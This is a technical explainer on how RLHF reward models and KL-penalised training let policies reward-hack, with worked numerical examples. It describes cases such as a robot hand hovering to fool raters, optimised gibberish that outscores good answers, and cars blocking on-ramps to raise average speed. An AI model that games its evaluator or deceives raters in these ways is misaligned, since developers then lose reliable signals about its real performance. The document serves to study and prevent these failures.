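# Reward Hacking and Evaluators That Fail Under Distribution Shift: Telling Them Apart and Choosing Remedies

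## Evaluators, policies and proxy rewards

Developers train many AI systems, including large chatbots, with an automatic evaluator, a program that scores the system's outputs. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This arrangement causes two kinds of problem. Reward hacking occurs when training or selection produces outcomes that score highly but achieve little of what the designers wanted. Failure under distribution shift occurs when an evaluator that scores familiar cases well scores unfamiliar ones poorly. People often use one name for both, partly because training can itself produce the unfamiliar cases.

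### What gets scored, and by what

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. For each situation, it assigns a probability to each possible action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the possible actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random. Over many attempts, it learns to switch the heater on when the room is cold, because that earns more reward. Reinforcement learning is this repeated process of acting, receiving a reward and adjusting the policy.

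For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response, which receives a single score in the standard setup. An outcome is whatever the evaluator judges, such as a response, a finished program or an arrangement of toy blocks. The target is what the designers want, expressed as a value for each outcome. Almost nobody can write the target down, so the evaluator's score stands in for it. Once developers optimise that score, it is a proxy reward.

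The oldest kind of evaluator is a reward function written as a formula or code. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes one for a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Developers still use written rewards heavily, for example when they train a model on mathematics by comparing its answers with known solutions, or on programming by running its code. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

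Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, a neural network that developers fit to human judgments. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting people's feedback on samples of a model's output, fitting a reward model to that feedback, and training the policy against the reward model.

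Developers can use an existing language model as a judge without training it for the grading task. They give it grading instructions, a question and two answers, and ask for a verdict. Lambert reproduces an early and influential prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to disregard the order and length of the answers, and to finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie. He reports that such judges tend to score lower than fitted reward models on tests of reward-model accuracy. The judge's verdicts still come from a trained network, so they can go wrong on unfamiliar material for much the same reasons as a reward model's scores.

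### From comparisons to a score

Raters find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert one, so most feedback of this kind comes in pairs. The developers take a prompt, sample two responses from the base policy (the model as it stands before any optimisation against the evaluator) and ask a rater which is better. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these choices to scores. Write E(A) and E(B) for the evaluator's scores of responses A and B. The Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

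P(A preferred to B) = exp(E(A)) / [exp(E(A)) + exp(E(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(E(A) − E(B)))].

Suppose the network currently scores A at 2 and B at 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, that a rater prefers A. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. Here it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Fitting adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the average loss over all comparisons. If three raters in four prefer A, the loss for this pair is lowest at a gap of ln 3, about 1.10, where the formula gives exactly 0.75. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers the same method for the networks behind many image generators, describes fitting as moving the predicted win probabilities towards the win rates in the data.

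The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top that outputs one number. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT inherited, this stage used about 33,000 prompts. Raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) still treats the Bradley-Terry formula and this loss as the standard pipeline.

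Only the gap between scores matters. Adding 10 to the scores of both A and B leaves the prediction for that pair unchanged, so a score of 2 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The formula also assumes that each response has a single underlying strength. If A beats B by a gap of 1 and B beats C by a gap of 1, then A must beat C by a gap of 2, which is a probability of 0.88, even if no rater ever compared A with C. The neural network also scores responses that no rater has seen in any pairing. It is used because people cannot read everything a model writes during training, but problems also arise when it scores these unseen responses.

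### Optimising the score

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the evaluator scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. This loop may run for thousands of batches or more. Without a constraint, it would push the policy towards the highest-scoring responses, however unlike the base policy's they are, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

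The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual implementation, which subtracts β × ln[new(y)/base(y)] from the score of each response y, where new(y) and base(y) are the probabilities of y under the trained and the base policy. A response that training has made ten times as likely has its score reduced by about 2.3β. The KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over the new policy's responses, so the training objective is the average score minus β times the divergence.

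For a fixed evaluator, the best possible policy under this objective has an exact form. Rafailov and colleagues give it with its normalising constant, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) as a plain proportionality:

new(y) ∝ base(y) × exp(E(y)/β).

At the optimum, every response must have the same net score, meaning its score minus the penalty, E(y) − β ln[new(y)/base(y)]. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a response with a lower net score to one with a higher net score would raise the average. Setting the net score equal to a constant and solving for new(y) gives the formula.

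The effect of beta is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the base policy responds to a prompt with an ordinary answer 999 times in 1,000 and an odd answer once in 1,000. The ordinary answer scores 1 and the odd answer scores 5.

| Beta | Share of odd answers at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 99.99% |

A smaller beta makes departures from the base policy cheaper, and probability flows to the top-scoring outcome however rare it used to be. If the odd answer deserves its 5, this is training at its best. If the 5 is the evaluator's mistake, training has taken an error that almost never came up and made it the system's normal behaviour. The formula contains the score and the base probability and nothing about whether the score is right, so the penalty holds back good departures and bad ones alike. (Real training runs only approximate this optimum. Its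 direction is what matters here.)

Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty as a way to preserve variety in the responses and to keep the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. In giving the second reason, they assume that the reward model is accurate near that distribution and less accurate elsewhere.

A developer can also use an evaluator without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, the developer samples N responses to a prompt, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that the expensive tiers of chat products often use related techniques. With the same two answers as before, the odd one wins whenever it appears in the sample, which happens about 1% of the time at N = 10, about 10% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000. Raising N therefore acts much like lowering beta. However, best-of-N depends only on the order of the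 scores, so an answer mistakenly scored 500 gains no more than one mistakenly scored 5, whereas in the KL formula the answer's weight grows exponentially with the size of the mistake. Rejection sampling, a close relative, fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring responses, typically picked from 10 to 30 or more per prompt. Any of these methods, if applied strongly enough, can lead to over-optimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the target falls.

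### When the cases change

A distribution is how often different cases come up. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a model's training or test data and the cases it meets in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings that performs very poorly on noisy ones, often with high confidence in its wrong transcriptions.

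In covariate shift, the frequencies of cases change, but the right verdict on any given case stays the same. A reward model fitted to comparisons of short news summaries faces covariate shift when the policy starts to produce long ones full of headings. The same raters with the same instructions could grade these well, but the reward model has seen hardly any. In concept shift, the right verdict on the same case changes. An answer that names the current prime minister deserves a high score the day before a change of government, but the same answer deserves a low score the day after. More data of the old kind would not help, because the old labels are now wrong.

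Much of the statistical work on shift assumes covariate shift. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and also untestable, since whoever deploys a model usually has few or no labels for the new cases. Being untestable is the worse problem for safety, because a system that relies on the assumption can fail silently. The assumption seems somewhat safer for a reward model, because the developer can keep the raters' instructions constant and pay for labels on the new responses if there is reason to worry.

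The distinction is less clear when the rater or evaluator sees only part of the outcome. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained from human feedback to grasp an object, but learned to hover between the camera and the object so that the evaluators believed it had a grip. Early on, a picture of the hand over the object was presumably decent evidence of a grasp, but by the end it was evidence of hovering. If the case is the picture, the correct judgment of the same picture changed, which is concept shift. If the case is the full three-dimensional scene, hovering never counted as grasping, and only its frequency changed. Anyone who uses the two terms therefore has to say first what counts as a case.

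### Two entries on a list of five

The habit of treating reward hacking and distribution shift as separate subjects comes largely from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al.). The paper lists five research problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight (supervision when consulting the true objective often would take too many resources), safe exploration, and robustness to distributional shift. It illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and sorts them by where in the process things went wrong.

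*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) classed reward hacking as a problem of wrong objectives. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and the fault persists "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The paper classed distributional shift as a problem of bad learning with the right objective. For example, a robot that has found harsh cleaning materials useful on factory floors does damage with them in an office. On this scheme, the two differ in whether better learning would cure the problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, kept the division, listing reward gaming under "specification" problems and distributional shift under "robustness" problems.

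The scheme works cleanly as long as the reward is given and only the agent learns. But Amodei and colleagues already noted that a learned reward function could be open to hacking if it had pathologically high values along even one dimension. In discussing scalable oversight, they also worried about "bad extrapolations from limited samples". Both concerns fit reward models rather well.

Learned rewards then became the normal way to train chatbots. Casper and colleagues credit RLHF with reducing reward hacking relative to hand-specified proxies, which makes sense because a person comparing two videos of the Lego task would not mistake a flipped block for a stacked one. But a reward model, unlike a formula for the height of a block, has to extrapolate from its training data. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues were listing "poor generalisation" by the reward model among the causes of specification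 gaming, their name for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective and misses its point. The answer to the 2016 question of whether better learning would cure the problem therefore depends on whether the policy or the reward model learns better. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gave the odd answer a 5 because no rater had ever seen anything like it. Better learning by the reward model would correct that score, while a policy that learned better would only find the answer sooner.

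## Where an evaluator errs and how outcomes get there

An evaluator that overrates an odd answer does no damage until something produces that answer. An explanation of a failure therefore has to cover both what is wrong with the score and how the system came to produce the misscored outcome. These questions are independent, because the error exists whether or not anyone trains against the score, and training can exploit errors with different origins.

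### Splitting the error in a score

Take any outcome and write V for its value by the target and E for the evaluator's score. Between them sits the label standard, L, which is the verdict that the designers' own rule or rating procedure would give if somebody applied it to that outcome. For a reward model, L is what the raters would say if they followed their instructions. It has a value even for responses that no rater has seen. The evaluator's error is then

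E − V = (E − L) + (L − V).

L cancels on the right, so the identity holds for any three values. It is not a finding or a standard formula from the literature. It is useful because developers can measure E − L far more easily than L − V. They can estimate E − L by paying raters to label an outcome and comparing the label with the score. They can't estimate L − V by collecting more labels of the same kind, because every label measures L.

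The gap L − V is specification error. In the Lego task, the code applied the designers' rule exactly, so E equalled L and all of the error was specification error. The simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera is another case, because the raters approved of it, making L high while V was low.

The gap E − L mostly appears when a fitted network replaces the raters. On outcomes like those in the network's training data, the gap is fitting error, caused by noisy labels, too few examples or too small a network. On other outcomes, it is extrapolation error.

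Subtracting these quantities requires a common scale, which a reward model lacks because the Bradley-Terry loss fixes only the gaps between scores. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, avoid this problem by defining a proxy as misspecified if it fails to rank outcomes as the target does. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves that if the score equals true quality, the KL-penalised optimum never lowers the share of responses above any given level of quality. The proof needs only that a response's weight rises with its quality, so the result extends to any score that ranks responses in the same order as V, whatever its units.

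The two gaps can also cancel. Suppose raters overrate flattering answers by 1, and the network was trained on so few of them that it scores them 1 lower than the raters would. E then equals V, and fitting the raters more faithfully would make the evaluator worse. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), which concerns models that choose their own training examples, splits a model's error into a misspecification bias, an estimation bias and an interaction term that increases the total when the biases point the same way and reduces it when they oppose each other. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) instead separates the effects of finite sampling, reward shift and clipping the KL penalty, which helps with analysing a training run but does not isolate a faulty label standard.

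### How an outcome reaches the error

When an outcome that the evaluator scores wrongly appears because of that score, the cause is optimisation against the evaluator. Examples include training against a reward model, best-of-N selection, and a person repeatedly rewriting an answer until its score rises. Wrongly scored outcomes can also appear without such optimisation. The base policy may have produced them all along, users may make new kinds of request, or a developer may train the policy on some other objective and change its style as a side effect.

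Crossing the kind of error with the route gives six cases:

| Kind of error | Reached through optimisation against the evaluator | Reached some other way |
|---|---|---|
| Specification error | A model trained on a loose format rule learns to add surplus reasoning blocks, which the rule still rewards | The base policy happens to write a confident wrong answer, and raters following their instructions approve it |
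| Fitting error | Best-of-100 selection returns an ordinary summary whose score happens to be too high | A reward model ranks two ordinary summaries in the wrong order during a routine accuracy test |
| Extrapolation error | Reinforcement learning finds gibberish that a reward model scores above good answers | Users start writing in a language that the raters' comparisons hardly covered, and the reward model misgrades the replies |

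The format rule comes from *R²PO* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason. The training reward required only that a response contain the tags marking its reasoning and answer, but the final evaluation script required the tags to appear exactly once. Format errors appeared in 0.125% of responses after 100 training steps, 2.75% after 2,000 and 46.625% after 3,000. The loophole was the same throughout, but training made the model use it more often.

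In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that optimised gibberish outscored good reference answers, while random gibberish scored low. Raters are unlikely to have compared anything like either kind, so the high scores must result partly from the optimisation and not from unfamiliarity alone.

Cases in the optimisation column are reward hacking if the outcome's value is low. A summary that wins on a lucky score may be only average, in which case it doesn't count. Cases in the extrapolation row are failures under distribution shift. The optimised gibberish is both, and neither label is more correct than the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, suggests viewing reward hacking as distribution shift, with optimisation querying the proxy where preference data barely constrain it. That view fits the gibberish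 well but not the surplus reasoning blocks, because the rule would have given them full marks however familiar they were.

Some definitions drop the route altogether. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as occurring when there exists a situation and an action whose proxy reward far exceeds the true reward. Read literally, this makes an evaluator with one absurd score hacked even if no policy ever goes near the action in question. The definition picks out a vulnerability, and it seems better to keep the word "hacking" for what happens when optimisation finds it. (A model can also exploit a flawed test whose score never trained or selected it, but such task gaming takes different evidence to establish.)

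### Four answers to one prompt

A small example shows the two questions working together. Suppose a base policy can give four answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Base probability | V | L | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 0.300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: plainly wrong | 0.600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: wrong, but fools raters | 0.099 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D: odd string that no rater has labelled | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

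The evaluator has learned the raters' verdicts on A, B and C perfectly, so its error on C is purely specification error. Its error on D is purely extrapolation error, because raters would give D a 0 but have not been asked about it. No term of the Bradley-Terry loss contains D, so the comparisons are equally consistent with D scoring 3, 0 or −10, and more comparisons among A, B and C would not change that.

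Now apply the KL formula, which multiplies each base probability by exp(E/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a beta of 0.25, A's weight is 0.300 × e⁴, or about 16.4. B's weight stays at 0.6, C's is about 5.4, and D's is 0.001 × e¹², or about 162.8. The total is 185.1, so A's share is 16.4/185.1, or 0.088. The same calculation for other betas gives:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average score |
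|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.40 |
| Beta 1 | 0.478 | 0.352 | 0.158 | 0.012 | 0.67 |
| Beta 0.5 | 0.561 | 0.152 | 0.185 | 0.102 | 1.05 |
| Beta 0.25 | 0.088 | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.879 | 2.75 |

Only A has any value, so A's share is also the average of the target. It peaks at about 0.562 near a beta of 0.53, then collapses while the average score keeps rising, which is over-optimisation. Up to the peak, the flawed evaluator still helps a lot, mainly by reducing B's share.

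The developer can repair either error. To repair D, the developer has raters label D and strings like it, then refits the reward model, which brings E(D) down to 0. To repair C, the developer has to change the standard itself, for instance by giving raters a reference solution to check against, so that L(C) and then E(C) fall to 0. At a beta of 0.25, the results are:

| Scores corrected | A | C | D |
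|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.088 | 0.029 | 0.879 |
| D only | 0.732 | 0.241 | below 0.001 |
| C only | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.905 |
| C and D | 0.959 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |

Each repair removes only the error it targets. With D corrected, A and C still have the same score, so optimisation cannot favour one over the other. As beta falls towards zero, B vanishes and A's share approaches 0.300/0.399, or 0.752. More labels from the same raters would not raise that limit, because the raters would approve C again. Correcting C alone changes almost nothing at this beta, because D already has most of the share.

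A sample from the uncorrected policy would also mislead a developer, because the larger error hides the smaller one. Convincing falsehoods (C) make up 2.9% of its answers, less than under the base policy, so the developer would see a problem with odd strings and hardly any problem with raters. Once the developer fixes the odd strings, nearly a quarter of the answers are convincing falsehoods.

Whether an outcome came about through optimisation is a matter of degree. At a beta of 1, 15.8% of answers are type C, but the base policy already produced that type 9.9% of the time. Optimisation is therefore responsible for only some of the type C answers, and nothing in an individual answer shows whether it is one of them. Type D at a beta of 0.25 is much clearer, because its share has grown from one in a thousand to nearly nine in ten.

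These figures describe the exact optimum, which a real run may never reach. A developer who draws 200 responses from the base policy has an 82% chance of never seeing D, and training cannot reinforce a response it never samples. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a similar point about policy-gradient training in general, which samples responses and reinforces those with high scores. It classes some reward errors as benign because the affected outputs have a low probability under the initial policy. Other errors can speed up progress, such as scoring a mediocre output too low, which steers the policy away from it. So the size of E − V on an outcome does not by itself determine how much harm the error will do.

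An average over outcomes has a related weakness. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* measures misalignment by averaging the absolute gap between proxy and true reward over the outcomes that the policy itself produces. In the example, that average is 0.10 under the base policy and 2.67 at a beta of 0.25, although not one score has changed. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, accordingly put the weight on the error at the responses that optimisation selects, since a reward model can be accurate on average over the raters' comparisons and badly wrong there. (They define the error as true utility minus score and then warn of places where it is large and positive. With that definition, overrated responses have a negative error.)

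Most published accounts treat the gap between the true objective and the evaluator's score as a single quantity. Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the proxy and treat wordiness, flattery and tampering with the evaluator as different ways to exploit it. Gans writes the reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature, and shows that the spurious part can come to dominate selection as the KL penalty weakens. Both descriptions are correct for the four answers, and both explain the collapse at low beta. But C's persuasiveness and D's unearned 3 would go into the same term, so a developer who knew only the size of that term could not tell whether to buy more labels or change what the raters do.

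### Two senses of "misspecified"

AI safety and statistics use the word "misspecified" differently. In AI safety, a misspecified reward is one that does not match what the designers want. The rank-order definition from Wang and colleagues covers a mismatch on any outcome, familiar or not, so both C and D make the reward in the example misspecified. C is the plainer case because the base policy writes it about one time in ten, so the reward is wrong about ordinary outcomes even before optimisation. In statistics, a model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true function. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) defines a well-specified model as one that can express the true conditional distribution.

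Specification error and statistical misspecification can each occur without the other. A network large enough to reproduce all the raters' verdicts, including their approval of C, is statistically well specified, but the reward is still wrong. Conversely, suppose raters judge answers only on accuracy, while the evaluator can use only an answer's length and number of headings. The raters' standard is right, but no setting of the evaluator's parameters will match it. Statistical misspecification contributes to E − L, whereas specification error is L − V.

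*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how much damage the statistical kind of error can do on its own. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the raters' comparisons. It treats β × ln[new(y)/base(y)] as the implied score of a response y, so the policy can express only scores that its parameters allow.

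The paper's example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a base policy that gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so raising the probability of the 2-point response always lowers that of the 3-point response. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the 2-point and 1-point responses. The 2-point response wins most of them, so the fit raises θ. With a beta of 10, θ comes out at about 0.1, the probability of the 3-point response drops from 33% to 30%, and the average true reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. This happens even though there are infinitely many labels and they contain no systematic mistake. A different mix of comparisons would have given a different θ, which is typical of misspecified models because their fit depends on which cases are most common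 in the data.

How common this is is debatable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* defends its assumption by arguing that modern models are expressive enough to approximate almost any true distribution. Gopalan and colleagues reply, in effect, that a language model has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompts and responses, so an exact match is the exception. Both can be right if the mismatch is usually small, but a mismatch that is small on familiar cases may be larger on others. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the understanding of how misspecification and covariate shift interact as "fairly immature".

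The literature on reward hacking uses "misspecification" in more than one sense. *R²PO* calls its loose format rule "Reward Misspecification", in the safety sense. Liu, Shi and Sun describe reward hacking as decision-making under "model misspecification", by which they mean any difference between the learned reward and true utility, whatever its source. Readers therefore have to check whether the word refers to a problem with the labels or with the network's ability to match them.

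### Unfamiliar to what?

Extrapolation error is error on outcomes unlike those the evaluator was trained on, so which errors count depends on the training outcomes. "Out of distribution", the usual phrase for unfamiliar cases, is also a relative term. Researchers who build detectors for such cases, mostly for images, state this explicitly. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for these detectors, defines out-of-distribution data only relative to a stated reference distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, lets the choice of distribution depend on the application.

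When an evaluator is inside a training loop, an outcome can be out of distribution relative to the evaluator's training data, the base policy's outcomes or the current policy's outcomes. Whether answer D is out of distribution, for example, depends on which reference is used. D is absent from the evaluator's training data, and the base policy writes it once in 1,000 attempts, but the current policy, at a beta of 0.25, writes it 88% of the time. For extrapolation error, the reference has to be the evaluator's training data, because those are the cases that constrain its scores.

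Much of the literature assumes that raters compared the base policy's own responses, so it can be casual about the difference between the base policy and the evaluator's data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to the difference between the policy during reinforcement learning and the fine-tuned model whose outputs trained the reward model. In that setup, the base policy matches the evaluator's data at the start, and only the current policy moves away from them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) starts from "off-policy" preferences, which compare responses that the current policy did not write, and describes a reward model that becomes inaccurate as the policy changes.

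The assumption can fail in either direction. If a developer fits a reward model to public comparisons between other companies' chatbots, the base policy's everyday responses may be unlike its training data even before any optimisation. Another developer may write strange responses by hand and have raters mark them down, so that the training data includes responses the base policy almost never produces.

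The KL penalty measures only distance from the base policy. Rafailov and colleagues' argument that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate holds only if the base policy's outcomes resemble the reward model's training data. With the public comparisons, the penalty would keep the policy close to responses that the reward model was never trained to score.

Even with the reference settled, there is no sharp line between outcomes that are in distribution and those that are out of it. *OpenOOD v1.5* gives the easy case of a car in a data set of animals, where such an image has zero probability. A language model gives almost any string some tiny probability, so for text one has to choose a threshold. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) considers photographs of changing brightness. At a moderate setting, a classifier's accuracy has fallen by about 13%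 but it still gets more than 80% of the images right, and the paper finds no simple answer to whether those images count as out of distribution. The line between fitting error and extrapolation error is blurred in the same way, but specification error remains distinct from both because it depends on what the raters would say, not on how unusual the outcome is.

### Casper and colleagues' classification

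The survey by Casper and colleagues is the most useful published comparison because it separates misspecification from misgeneralisation and connects both to reward hacking. Under misspecification, it describes two limits on what a reward function can represent. First, a single function may not capture even one person's values, which depend on context and change over time. Second, people disagree, and the survey cites agreement rates of 63% to 77% among raters and between raters and researchers. Standard methods treat this disagreement as noise, so the learned reward favours the majority's preference.

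Misgeneralisation, by contrast, can arise "even from correctly-labeled training data". Many reward functions fit the same set of comparisons, and the one that training produces may rely on an incidental feature that stops tracking quality in new cases. According to the survey, this ambiguity can persist even with infinite data. In the example of the four answers, if D never appears in the data, any score for D fits, however many comparisons of the other answers are added.

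Casper and colleagues trace reward hacking to both misspecification and misgeneralisation. They add that real systems never reach the lowest possible loss, which corresponds to fitting error, and that reward models learn what people approve of, which may differ from what benefits them. On their account, reward hacking results from strongly optimising an imperfect proxy, and any of these problems can make the proxy imperfect, which agrees with the grid above. They also note that language models trained without a KL penalty often learn to produce nonsense. This example probably belongs with the optimised gibberish, as extrapolation error reached by optimisation.

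The survey's categories do not exactly match the split between E − L and L − V. Answer C, which fools the raters, would fall under the survey's heading of problems with human feedback, not under misspecification. The same heading would cover a case where raters compare two types of action. They always recognise that the first is worth 1. They recognise the second as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merits in the other 60% and judge it worthless. The first wins 60% of the comparisons although the second averages at least 4, so a reward model that learned those comparisons perfectly would prefer the worse action. This report treats that as specification error, along with the misled raters and the outvoted minority (if the target gives the minority any weight). The survey's headings follow the stages of RLHF, which suits someone auditing a pipeline. Splitting at L groups the problems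 by whether more labels of the same kind would help.

The survey also separates failures of the policy from failures of the reward model. Even if every training reward was correct, a policy can become competent at pursuing a wrong goal that happened to coincide with the right one throughout training. Wang and colleagues list this problem, goal misgeneralisation, among terms synonymous with reward hacking or closely related to it. Casper and colleagues' separation seems better, because if E equals V on every outcome, the score has no error to exploit and a developer would find no fault in the evaluator.

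## Optimising a reward that is wrong from the start

A reward that is misspecified from the start assigns the wrong scores to outcomes that the base policy already produces fairly often, such as answer C, the falsehood that fools raters. Training can exploit such an error just by making a fairly common bad outcome more common, without the policy finding any new behaviour.

Hardly any reward matches the target perfectly, so researchers have tried to define how wrong a reward can be before optimising it does harm.

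### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the average proxy reward and lower the average true reward. Otherwise, they are unhackable. A tie between two policies under either reward does not count as a disagreement.

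Their example is a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic and 0 to the other rooms is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic (proxy 1, true 1) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (proxy 0, true 2). A proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom still ignores the kitchen, but it is unhackable because a combination with a higher proxy score is never worth less to the owner than one with a lower score.

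That guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 under both the second proxy and the true reward. Another policy always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. It averages 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When all randomised policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two rewards weight these frequencies in different proportions, some small change in the frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other. The same holds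 if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, since these still leave room for small changes in every direction. But for any finite list of policies that vary enough, a true reward always has some unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant.

The paper calls its own definition of hackability "arguably too strict". The definition counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as a disagreement, although optimisation is unlikely to find one. The paper's example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. It also stresses that a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice. The definition is less useful for telling failures apart, because a tiny fitting error can make a reward just as hackable as a rule that rewards lies. Nearly every reward in use is therefore hackable, so a developer learns little from hearing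 that theirs is.

### Proxies that stop tracking the target

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a less strict definition than Skalse and colleagues. They argue that a useful definition has to exclude rewards that nobody would choose as a proxy. Optimising the exact negative of the true reward, for example, would make things worse, but it would be odd to call that hacking. A definition also needs a threshold for how bad the result must be. They use the base policy to set both criteria. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses this definition in its proofs, also describes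 it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars move among human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use average speed as the proxy. In ordinary driving, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher. When optimised for average speed, however, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps. Motorway traffic flowed freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

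The four answers from the previous section show what this definition includes and leaves out. Under the base policy, E and V have a correlation of about 0.79, so E is a reasonable proxy. Optimisation is reward hacking at a beta of 0.25, where the average of the target ends below the base policy's, but not at a beta of 0.5, where it ends above. Once the developer has corrected answer D, no value of beta gives reward hacking in this sense, because the share of correct answers only rises. Yet the share of convincing falsehoods more than doubles at a beta of 0.25, which the definition misses because it depends only on the policy's average value.

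The definition does lead to a useful guarantee. Write r for the correlation, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions have moved from the base policy's. It is the ratio of each visit's new frequency to its old frequency, minus 1, averaged over the new policy's visits. If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, then with a χ² of 1 the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5. With a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the developer can't rule out a loss.

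The usual KL penalty for language models compares action probabilities, whereas this bound depends on visit frequencies. The difference matters when actions have delayed effects. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the reductions accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can provide a general guarantee of this kind. They therefore penalise the change in visits, which they estimate with a second network trained to distinguish the new policy's visits from the base policy's.

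The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Each penalty column shows the best result across the penalty types and strengths tested.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
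| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
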